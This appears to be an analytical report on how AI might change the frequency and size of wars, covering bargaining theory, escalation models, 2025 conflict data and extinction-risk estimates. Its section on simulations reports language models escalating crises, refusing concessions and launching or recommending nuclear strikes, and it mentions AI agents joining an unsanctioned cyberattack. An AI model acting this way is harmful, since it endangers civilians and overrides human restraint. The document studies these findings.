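Several actors might also rely on copies of the same AI system, which would make their decisions similar. With ten actors that each have a 10% chance of joining a war, an average of one joins, whether or not their decisions are linked. If they decide independently, there is a 35% chance that none joins, a 39% chance that exactly one does, and practically no chance that all ten do. If they all follow identical advice, there is a 90% chance that none joins and a 10% chance that all ten do.

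Real copies would see different information and serve different interests, so their decisions would be less alike than this. They might also find it easier to predict one another and avoid war. Still, the number of actors can be a poor guide to the number of independent decisions, and a continuum requires some of those decisions to differ.

### The dispute over great powers

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a world with several great powers is more dangerous than one with two. In 1964, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that more powers make war less likely because each power has less attention to give any one rival and more relationships that a war could damage. They also argued that an arms build-up looks less threatening to each rival when it could be aimed at several of them.

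Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year and developed the argument in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Two dominant powers know whom to watch and can balance each other by building up their own strength. With more powers, each depends on allies, may misjudge who will fight, and may have to follow an ally into a war because it cannot let that ally be defeated.

These arguments partly concern different quantities. Deutsch and Singer mainly give reasons for wars to start less often. Waltz's point about allies is also a reason for wars to become larger once they start. A world with several great powers could therefore have fewer wars and a heavier tail in the distribution of war sizes.

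Historical evidence has not settled the question. The clearest example of a two-power world, the Cold War, was also the first period with nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell whether the number of powers or the weapons kept the great powers from fighting each other. *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* raises a different objection to Waltz. If wars come from changes that disturb the balance of power, a theory about stable balances focuses on the wrong thing, and the number of powers may matter less than how quickly their relative strength changes.

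AI weakens part of the case on each side. An actor with enough AI systems could watch every rival closely, so attention would no longer be scarce in the way Deutsch and Singer assumed. Better analysis might also prevent some of the misjudgements that worried Waltz. But it would not remove the pressure to rescue an ally, and rapid changes in AI could make each actor's strength harder to judge.

### Small wars that could feed a great-power war

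Even if AI mainly increased the number of small conflicts, some of them could draw in great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines this possibility and asks whether conflicts such as civil wars and proxy wars are within a factor of ten of great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk in an age of advanced AI. It cites 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since the data began in 1946.

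Their model of direct escalation multiplies four quantities:

$$R_{\text{conflict}} \times R_{\text{involvement}} \times R_{\text{escalation}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de-escalation}})$$

These are the rate of smaller conflicts, the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the confrontation then escalates, and the chance that nobody defuses it. Because the result includes the rate of conflicts, it is better understood as the expected rate of great-power wars that start this way, although the paper calls it a conditional probability.

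The last factor deserves the most attention. If diplomats defuse 90% of dangerous confrontations, a fall to 80% doubles the number of resulting wars, the same effect as doubling the number of small conflicts. No proxy war led to a war between great powers during the Cold War, which the paper attributes to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders then had hours to decide, could communicate directly and broadly understood each other's nuclear red lines. They could also blame a proxy for acting on its own. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could weaken several of these safeguards.

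Its present-day examples include the South China Sea, India and Pakistan, which now have opposing great-power backers, and Sudan, where six outside states are involved. A separate model covers the slower effects of many small conflicts. These conflicts can make great powers more suspicious of one another and lead states to change patrons. They also let armies test AI weapons in battle, which encourages rivals to build their own.

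According to the paper, more small conflicts would probably make great-power war more likely as AI advances. But its probability terms describe only how likely a risk is to rise, not by how much. It also gives no numerical estimate of the risk from great-power war, so it cannot show that the risk from small conflicts is within a factor of ten of it. Some of the causes it describes overlap, especially the spread of AI to new actors, so treating the paths separately could count the same danger more than once.

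The war-size model also risks double counting. A small conflict that grows into a great-power war is recorded as one very large war, so the tail already reflects how often this has happened. AI would make the tail heavier only if it turned a larger share of small wars into large ones.

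## What cheaper fighting would do

Rivals often avoid war because fighting is expensive. AI could make it cheaper, since machines can replace soldiers and cheap drones can destroy far more expensive equipment. The bargaining theory of war gives some idea of what would follow.

### Why a peaceful deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen when they destroy things both sides value. Two sides that agreed on how a war would probably end could divide what they were disputing accordingly and avoid the fighting. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) compares the shift to this view of war with the Copernican revolution, though on a smaller scale.

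Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A can expect $p - c_A$ from fighting and B can expect $1 - p - c_B$. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize, $x$, satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With even odds, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6 if fighting costs each side 0.1, but only from 0.48 to 0.52 if it costs each side 0.02.

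A deal can still fail for three reasons. The sides may have private information about their strength or determination, and a motive to mislead each other about it. One side may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the deal. Or the prize may be impossible to divide, although Fearon doubts this is common, since states can pay each other or trade one issue for another.

When fighting costs less, a smaller disagreement about who would win is enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose two states each put their own chance of winning at 0.55. If fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, each insists on at least 0.45 of it, and they can settle. If it would cost each side 0.02, each insists on at least 0.53, and no split can satisfy both.

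Real disagreements can be much larger. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be stronger than Russia thought, and revealing the war plan to support that claim could have ruined the plan.

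The costs in this model are relative to the prize, so making the prize five times as valuable has the same effect as cutting the cost of war to a fifth. Martin suggests in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that advanced AI could raise the stakes between great powers by making the future seem more all-or-nothing. Filson and Werner (2007) found in *Sensitivity to Costs of Fighting versus Sensitivity to Losing the Conflict* that greater sensitivity to costs often has the opposite effect to greater reluctance to make concessions, so if AI made states less sensitive to costs and more reluctant to concede, the two changes would often reinforce each other.

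### Whether wars would start more often

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon suggests that changes such as better military medicine, easier government borrowing and missile defence might make war more likely by making it less burdensome for everyone. But he only conjectures that a narrow bargaining range makes war more likely, and his own earlier model shows that it doesn't always.

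In that model, A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight. Suppose A knows only that B's costs lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If A's own costs are 0.1, its best demand carries a 25% risk of war. If A's costs fall to 0.02, its best demand is larger and the risk rises to 45%. But if B's possible costs also shrink by four-fifths, to between 0 and 0.04, A's best demand is smaller and the risk returns to 25%.

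Cheaper fighting is therefore most dangerous when uncertainty about who would win does not shrink along with the costs. That uncertainty may well grow. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. He is writing about war between AI and humanity, but two states comparing their AI forces would have much the same problem.

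Low costs also make surprise attacks more tempting. In Fearon's model, no peaceful deal can hold if striking first instead of second improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. That advantage must exceed 20 percentage points if each side's costs are 0.1, but only 4 points if they are 0.02.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that war may not break out even when Fearon's conditions hold, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. This fits Richardson's finding that wars begin at random. Cheaper fighting could raise the chance of war in each crisis without making any particular war easier to predict.

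There is little direct evidence on autonomous weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more readily when they can send machines, but RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) calls the effect of unmanned weapons on decision-makers unclear.

Leaders who order a war also risk their own hold on power as well as soldiers' lives. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815–1975 in which 29.5% of governments that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years, compared with 44% of those that had started the war they lost. Machines would not remove this risk, or the risk of nuclear escalation between nuclear powers. *The puzzle of war* also points to an opposing trend, in which societies value each life more and so give more weight to deaths in war. Autonomous weapons should therefore encourage war most where a government expects to win easily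 and its enemy has no nuclear weapons.

### How wars could become more frequent but less deadly

Cheaper fighting could change how many wars begin, how long each side keeps fighting and how many people die each month. Fearon's figures for wars involving at least one great power show that these can change independently.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Average duration in years | 5.3 | 1.0 |
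| Average great-power battle deaths per war | 152,000 | 39,000 |
| Average battle deaths per country per year of fighting | 6,000 | 34,000 |

Fighting became nearly six times as intense, but wars became so much shorter that the average war killed about a quarter as many people. Because the two periods leave out the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, we can learn little about the largest wars from these averages.

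AI could have the reverse effect, with fewer deaths in each month of fighting but longer wars. A government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less pressure at home to stop.

The next table shows how the effects could combine. It starts with 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 combatants, with sizes that follow Clauset's tail exponent of 0.53. Each row adds one change to the row above. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, except that 0.37 is roughly the exponent that results from halving the chance of a war ending after each step of escalation.

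| Change | Number of wars | Median battle deaths | Wars with at least 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37,000 | 2.6 |
| Wars become twice as common | 200 | 37,000 | 5.1 |
| Each war kills a tenth as many people | 200 | 3,700 | 1.5 |
| Wars grow more easily (exponent 0.37) | 200 | 6,500 | 6.6 |

In the last row, the typical war kills less than a fifth as many people as at the start, but enormous wars are two and a half times as common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that an increase in the number of wars could outweigh a fall in deaths per war. If deaths per war fell tenfold and the exponent stayed the same, wars would have to become about 3.4 times as frequent to keep the number above a given size unchanged. A modest change in the exponent can have a similar effect to that increase in frequency.

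In practice, the changes would probably be linked. *Why Onset Matters* (Siberdt 2025) found that how a civil war begins helps predict its intensity and duration. If cheap fighting drew states into wars over minor disputes, those wars might also be easier to end.

### Whether machines would spare people or let wars grow

Supporters of autonomous weapons hope that machines would do the fighting while people stay out of range. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2016) notes that autonomous systems may reduce the number of soldiers an operation needs by letting one do the work of many. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, supporters also argue that machines would choose targets without fear, anger or stress and could follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do.

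A side whose machines have lost might fight on with people, whereas this view assumes it will give up. Precision doesn't guarantee fewer deaths either, because it spares civilians only if commanders want to spare them, and it makes each strike more useful, which gives armies a reason to carry out more strikes.

The opposing view is that a shortage of willing people has helped keep wars small. Mass mobilisation after 1789 eased that limit, and autonomous weapons could ease it much further. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that autonomous weapons, unlike remote-controlled ones, don't need human operators. The public could also become more tolerant of war, since fewer families would lose anyone. With fewer people on the battlefield, a government could also hide more of what happened there.

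*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an extreme version of this, in which states deploy fleets of tens of millions of drones that keep fighting even as the populations they were defending die out. The scenario is a possibility, not a forecast. A long war of that kind would need factories and power stations that run without people.

Cheaper weapons may not make wars cheaper because, as Fearon observes, states partly choose what a war costs them by deciding how long and how hard to fight. If a drone costs a hundredth as much as the weapon it replaces, a government may buy a hundred times as many and spend the same amount.

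The hopeful view seems stronger for limited wars, in which a government can accept defeat, and the opposing view for wars in which a government fears for its survival and has reason to use everything it can build. If both are right, small wars would become smaller and the largest would become larger, making the tail heavier. Both possibilities deserve attention now because, according to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, large-scale deployment looks increasingly likely and none of the countries leading in autonomous weapons has adopted binding rules on them.

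### Whether AI could help rivals reach agreements

AI might also make deals easier to find. If both sides trusted the same forecast of a war, their estimates of their own chances of winning would no longer add up to more than 1. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of their military chances because an enemy refused to back down in a crisis. He suggests that leaders may misjudge their chances more because wars are hard to predict than because the enemy keeps secrets, in which case better forecasting could help a lot.

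Secrets are harder to deal with. An AI inspector could in principle examine both sides' war plans, report only the odds and delete everything else. In 1904, that would have let Japan reveal its strength without revealing its plan. But each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector or hidden forces from it. Hidden forces would be harder to rule out if they were software, which is easier to conceal than battleships.

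Replacing soldiers with drones also weakens an older way of showing determination. Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Stationing troops in an ally's country can meet this condition because it puts their lives at risk, but stationing drones there may not.

The hardest problem is to make promises binding while power is shifting. A state that is growing stronger may promise to stay moderate, but once it is strong it can demand more. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now. Let $p_1$ be the rising state's chance of winning today and $p_2$ its chance after the shift. Let $c$ be the cost of war to its rival, as a share of the prize's total value over time, and let $1-\delta$ be the share of that value that falls before the shift. In Fearon's model, the rival attacks if

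$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)$$

Suppose each state would have an even chance of winning a war today, and a tenth of the prize's value comes from the period before the shift in power. If fighting costs 10% of the prize's value, the rival attacks when the rising state's chance of winning after the shift will exceed about 57%. Cutting the cost to 2% lowers that threshold only to about 56%, so cheaper fighting makes little difference in this case.

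The speed of the shift matters much more than the cost of fighting, because the rising state can offer at most the whole prize until the shift happens. If only a hundredth of the prize's value comes before the shift, a rise from 50% to 51% in that state's chance of winning is enough to cause war at either cost. The model exaggerates the danger by ruling out any guarantee about the future, but it shows why a sudden advance in AI could cause a war that both sides expected to be expensive.

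*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) likewise identifies a mismatch between military and political power as a key driver of war. A state whose AI forces grew much faster than its political influence would have such a mismatch.

The rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. An AI model is easier to share than a province because the owner keeps the original, but chips and factories cannot be copied this way.

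An AI system that monitored a treaty might also penalise violations automatically. But this would solve the commitment problem only if the stronger side could not take control of the system after the shift, which would be hard to guarantee if that side's strength came from its AI.

### Measuring wars that kill few people

The standard list of wars leaves out those with few combatant deaths, so researchers could mistake a series of wars between machines for a period of peace, even if those wars were as destructive as earlier ones.

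The shape of the distribution could change too. Suppose destruction in a war, $D$, follows a power law with tail exponent $k$, and deaths grow in proportion to $D^b$. The tail exponent for deaths is then $k/b$. If machine wars kill people mainly when the wars become large, $b$ is greater than 1, and deaths have a heavier tail than destruction.

In an extreme case, wars would kill hardly anyone until one side's defences collapsed, and would then kill a great many people. Death tolls would be either very low or very high, with a gap between them, even though the amount of destruction ranged from small to large without a gap. Whether AI conflicts formed a continuum of sizes could therefore depend on whether researchers counted deaths or destruction.

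The closest substitute for battle deaths is total deaths, including civilians who die because power, water or hospitals fail. The total is harder to count, but we can compare it with totals from past wars.

Measuring a war's size by economic losses as a share of national income would count damage that kills nobody directly, such as an attack on data centres. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that such an attack alone might do substantial harm. However, estimates of economic losses in older wars are unreliable.

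*The LLM Mirage* (2026) emphasises exchange ratios, which compare the cost of using force with the cost of the damage it does. If a $1,000 drone destroys a $5 million tank, the ratio is 5,000 to 1. The ratio measures how cheap it is to attack, not how large a war is.

Another option is the share of territory that changes hands, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed as a measure of how easy conquest is. It would capture a conquest that killed nobody but miss a devastating war that ended in stalemate.

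Researchers would have to refit the distribution to past wars whichever measure they chose. Total deaths seem the best choice for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, since a war that destroys only machines is a much smaller disaster than one that kills millions. But a bloodless war that gave one side permanent control over the other would then have a severity of zero.

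## What experiments and current conflicts show about AI in war

AI systems have not yet fought a war on their own. The most direct evidence of how they might behave comes from simulated crises in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or advise them. These experiments can address whether AI systems take larger steps towards war than people do, which records of battle deaths cannot. Current wars show how armies use AI and whether most conflicts are still small.

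### The first simulations

Much of this research follows an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who had five language models control eight invented nations. Each simulation started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but every model escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Some escalation was sudden and hard to predict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results.

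There were many mild actions and a few extreme ones, as one would expect from a heavy tail. But these were single actions, not whole wars, and too few were extreme to tell whether intermediate sizes were missing.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how people and language models handled a fictional US crisis with China. The 214 human participants, who came from government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities, formed 48 teams that each advised the US president over two moves. Language models then played the same crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed a lot with the details of the scenario. AI may therefore take larger steps than people in some situations, but two moves are too few to show how a war would grow, and the players had no nuclear options.

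### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 longer games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models, or two copies of one model, led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move and announces its own. It then chooses its actual move, which can differ from the one it announced. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a score that the models cannot see. Returning to the starting positions scores 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and full strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher score gains territory in proportion to the gap, and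 a large enough lead wins the game.

The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in its 14 games.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, and 850 in 16. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of a rule that simulates accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

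Eight of the 30 options involve some concession, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. After one side took any nuclear-level action, including a warning, the other side moved to a lower level in the next turn only 25% of the time. After an action scoring 450 or more, it did so 14% to 18% of the time, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses.

Most past wars were small, but almost all of these games passed the nuclear threshold and most ended near the top of the scale. The rules explain at least some of this difference. A side that concedes while its opponent presses on loses territory, and a threat against cities has its full effect on territory only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. Accidents, which happened in 86% of the games, only make things worse. The briefings also push the models to act. According to one, the side that strikes first will probably survive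 and the other "faces total annihilation".

The scores are a poor measure of severity too. A threat to destroy cities scores 850, while a campaign of several nuclear strikes scores 725, so a game with a higher peak score may involve fewer deaths. Payne counts any score of 450 or more as nuclear use, even if the action is only a threat. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be somewhat lower than the 95% he reports.

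Payne's most useful result for the war-size model may be that the same crisis escalated to different levels depending on which AI models played it. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning, which scores 125. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and Claude and Gemini reached 850. If countries relied on different models, the size of a war could depend on which models faced each other, which would help spread outcomes over a wide range. But each pairing played only a few games, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

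Deadlines also made a large difference to GPT-5.2, whose median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. But the deadlines changed the stakes too, so this is not good evidence about faster fighting. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns won all of the disputed minerals. A losing side had no later turn to recover, much like a state that expects its rival to overtake it permanently. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

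### Studies of single decisions

Much larger studies have asked models to make one decision at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

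In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

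This looks far more cautious than Payne's result, but it measures single decisions, and Payne's games had about 31 each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had an 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or nuclear use, 92% of games would include at least one. If each had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. Decisions within a crisis are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that repeated decisions explain much of the difference between the two studies, though probably not all. A model that seems safe in a test of single decisions could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis.

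Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on the last move of a fictional contest for resources. Each model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons. Launching guarantees victory and cannot lead to retaliation. The instructions say that the country's leaders expect to win, and they don't mention civilians or ethics. Each model played three versions in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

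In one version, the country is certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Instructing Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction didn't mention the decision.

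A launch rate therefore depends partly on the prompt. Even zero launches in 30 runs is not very reassuring, because a model with a true launch rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of producing that result. A rate much lower than 10% would still be alarming for a decision that could kill millions of people.

These two studies also provide some evidence on whether copies of the same AI system would act alike. If they did, a small conflict could draw in everyone who relied on that system, or no one. In Touchent's simple contest, many models made the same choice in every run. In the benchmark's more ambiguous scenarios, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Copies may act alike when the instructions make one answer look obvious, and differ when the situation is unclear. Real crises are usually unclear, which is mildly encouraging, but a government could give its system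 instructions that remove the ambiguity.

### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found much less escalation in a game with different rules (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

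The two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game may cause the escalation, rather than a general tendency of the models. Others blame the text that models learn from, which contains a lot of strategic theory about threats and relatively little about how countries calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version of their experiment too few times to show which explanation is right. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list.

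The source of escalation matters for the analogy with past wars. If escalation comes from the goals, governments still control much of the risk, because they decide what to ask of their AI systems. But governments at war usually want to win on their own terms, so a game with an explicit goal may be more realistic. If escalation comes from the models themselves, it would be a new influence on war, absent from the historical record and shared by every country using similar models.

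### What a size distribution would require

A size distribution would need a measure of how destructive each simulated war was, preferably in deaths. The studies above instead report how often models chose certain actions, how far they escalated or how consistently they answered.

Sample size should be the easier problem, because researchers could run a simulated crisis thousands of times, whereas nobody can add more wars to the historical list. Choosing which crises to run is harder. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one, so it would look restrained or extreme depending on which kind a researcher ran. Mixing the two in equal numbers might split its peak escalation levels into a low cluster and a high one, but that gap would come from the choice of scenarios, and we would learn little from it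 about real conflicts. To avoid this, the mix would have to match how often each kind of crisis occurs in the world.

More runs would not remove a bias in the model. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely, but it may still be a poor guide to reality. Researchers need to compare its choices with something outside the simulation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) attempts this by comparing eight models' moves in a dispute over Greenland with the behaviour of states in real territorial crises between 1945 and 2015. No such comparison is possible for a nuclear war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

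The players also have nothing to lose. The same is true of human wargamers, and League and Dawson say wargames in general encourage people to act when real leaders would wait. Finally, companies replace their models within months. Payne expected newer models to soon overtake the ones he tested, and they have. His results show what language models can do under certain rules, but they are weak evidence of how an army's AI would behave in ten years.

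### Conflicts and deaths in 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), an announcement from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts 65 real-world conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the program's records began in 1946. There were 61 in 2024, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025). Thirteen of the 65 conflicts in 2025 were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year, up from 11 in 2024.

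The number of active conflicts between states doubled twice, from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. This exaggerates the change in how often wars begin, because the count includes conflicts that began in earlier years and can include conflicts with far fewer deaths than the 1,000 that the Correlates of War project requires. Some of the eight are also closely connected. For example, Israel's conflicts with Iran and Syria count separately but belong to the same regional crisis.

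About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives the figures behind this total, using the same Uppsala data.

| Type of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Conflicts involving a state | About 153,000 |
| Deliberate killing of civilians by states or organised groups | 76,500 |
| Conflicts between non-state groups | About 14,500 |

PRIO puts the 2024 total at 188,000, so deaths rose by about 57,000. Deliberate killings of civilians rose by about 62,000, from 14,200 to 76,500, so deaths in the other categories must have fallen slightly. The main cause of the increase was the violence in Sudan, where paramilitary fighters massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. The worst change of the year was therefore in a very old kind of violence, which a count of battle deaths would leave out.

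The conflicts of 2025 still follow the familiar pattern of many small conflicts and a few very large ones. The count includes conflicts that kill at least 25 people in a year. If Clauset's tail exponent of 0.53 applied from 25 deaths upwards, one would expect about nine of the 65 conflicts to reach 1,000 deaths, and the deadliest would typically kill about 130,000 people. In fact, 13 reached 1,000, and the deadliest, the war between Russia and Ukraine, killed at least 94,700.

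The match is closer than one could reasonably expect, because Clauset estimated the exponent from whole wars between states with more than 7,061 deaths, while these figures cover single years and come mostly from civil conflicts. The comparison also uses only two numbers, which many other curves would fit. But it means that some armies' use of AI has not yet changed the pattern enough to be obvious.

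### Where the war in Ukraine falls

The war in Ukraine, the best current example of a large war with modern technology, accounted for about 62% of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025. The median interstate war on the historical list killed about 8,000 combatants in total. The war in Ukraine killed about 12 times as many people in one year, although Uppsala's figure includes civilians who died in the fighting.

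Clauset's fitted curve implies that about 13 of the 95 interstate wars since 1823 would be at least as large as that one year of fighting. If every year from Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 to the end of 2025 had been as deadly as that one, about 380,000 combatants would have been killed. About six of the 95 wars would be at least that large, or one about every 30 years. The Second World War killed about 44 times that many combatants.

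The war is very large but well within the range of past wars. It is little evidence of how AI affects the tail, because a single example would not reveal the change even if AI had made wars of this size twice as common. The war does show that an interstate war can stay extremely deadly into its fourth year without growing into a world war or a nuclear one, even when one side has a huge nuclear arsenal.

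### Speed, cost and the number of actors

Armed forces already use AI to speed up targeting, and *What is Human in Judgment?* reports this use in the American war against Iran. Nobody has measured whether faster targeting leads to more rounds of escalation before a war ends. The simulations can't fill this gap because most of their turns don't represent any length of time. One exception is NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary over five turns that represented about 24 hours. However, it tested whether the AI's behaviour resembled Russian strategy, not whether AI makes a crisis move faster.

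People still make the most important decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI can still influence those decisions through the assessments and options it gives leaders. The experiments suggest that this advice could be aggressive and depend on small details of wording, but they don't show how often leaders would follow it.

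The war in Ukraine suggests that fighting with machines does not necessarily keep people out of danger. Both armies rely heavily on drones, yet tens of thousands of people died there in 2025. The death toll does not prove that drones made the war deadlier, and neither would knowing what share of the deaths they caused, because artillery might have killed many of the same soldiers without them. Most drones also still depend on human pilots, so the war is better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones.

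Cheaper weapons may have contributed to the rise in conflicts between states. Shawn Davies, an analyst at Uppsala University, instead points to international tensions and changes in the global security order. Two years of sharp increases are too little data to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence is mixed on whether cheap technology is increasing the number of conflicts and armed groups. More conflicts involved states in 2025 than in any year since 1946, and Rustad reports a record number of states and groups that deliberately killed civilians. But if cheap technology were making it much easier for small groups to fight, we would expect more fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, and that fighting caused fewer deaths in 2025 than in any year since 2013.

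In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 AI agents had joined one unsanctioned cyberattack. This is evidence that many agents can act together, but in the war-size model, cooperating agents may be closer to one large actor than to many small ones.

The AI systems now in use can't be used to estimate a distribution of war sizes, because they find targets or give advice within wars that people start, expand and end. There are also far too few of these wars to estimate one. At the historical rate, it would take about 90 years to collect 25 new interstate wars above Clauset's threshold, and even then only a large change in the exponent would be detectable.

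Yearly death tolls could reveal a change much sooner. With 65 active conflicts, each year could add several dozen escalation factors. Within a decade, researchers could compare these factors between conflicts where armies rely heavily on AI and conflicts where they do not. They would first need a record of which armies use AI and for what, but armies have strong reasons to keep that secret.

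## Estimates of the chance of an extinction-scale war

The largest war on record is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. A war that killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today would be about 480 times as large. A few researchers have estimated the chance of such a war by extending a curve fitted to the sizes of past wars. Their estimates range from about 1% this century to practically zero.

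### Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths

Clauset's power law covers only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which make up 51 of the 95 on the list. The chance that a new war kills 8 billion people is therefore the chance that it passes that threshold, multiplied by the chance that a war above the threshold grows that large:

$$P = \frac{51}{95}\left(\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{7{,}061}\right)^{-0.53} \approx 0.00033$$

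The estimated chance that any one interstate war kills everybody is about 3 in 10,000. Moving the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 in either direction gives roughly 1 or 9 in 10,000. At the historical rate, about 39 interstate wars would begin between now and 2100, so the chance that at least one of them kills everybody would be about 1.3%, with a range of 0.5% to 3.4%.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also estimated a chance of 3 in 10,000 per war, and he put the chance of a war at least twice as bad as the Second World War at 1 in 200. The two figures imply a tail exponent of about 0.5, close to Clauset's. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both men used the Correlates of War data. For less extreme cases, Ohio State University's Mershon Center reports that Braumoeller gave a 2% chance that a war is as deadly to combatants as the First World War,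 and about a 1% chance that it is worse than any international war of the past two centuries. Clauset's curve gives 1.2% and 0.9%.

Using Braumoeller's figure, the researcher Stephen Clare estimated that the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 is about 1.2% if a war begins every two years. Clare's own best guess was about 1%. He gave 35% credence to wars continuing at the old rate, each with a 6 in 10,000 risk of reaching extinction level, which is twice Braumoeller's figure. He gave the other 65% to a more durable peace, with one war every five years and half as much risk per war as in the first case.

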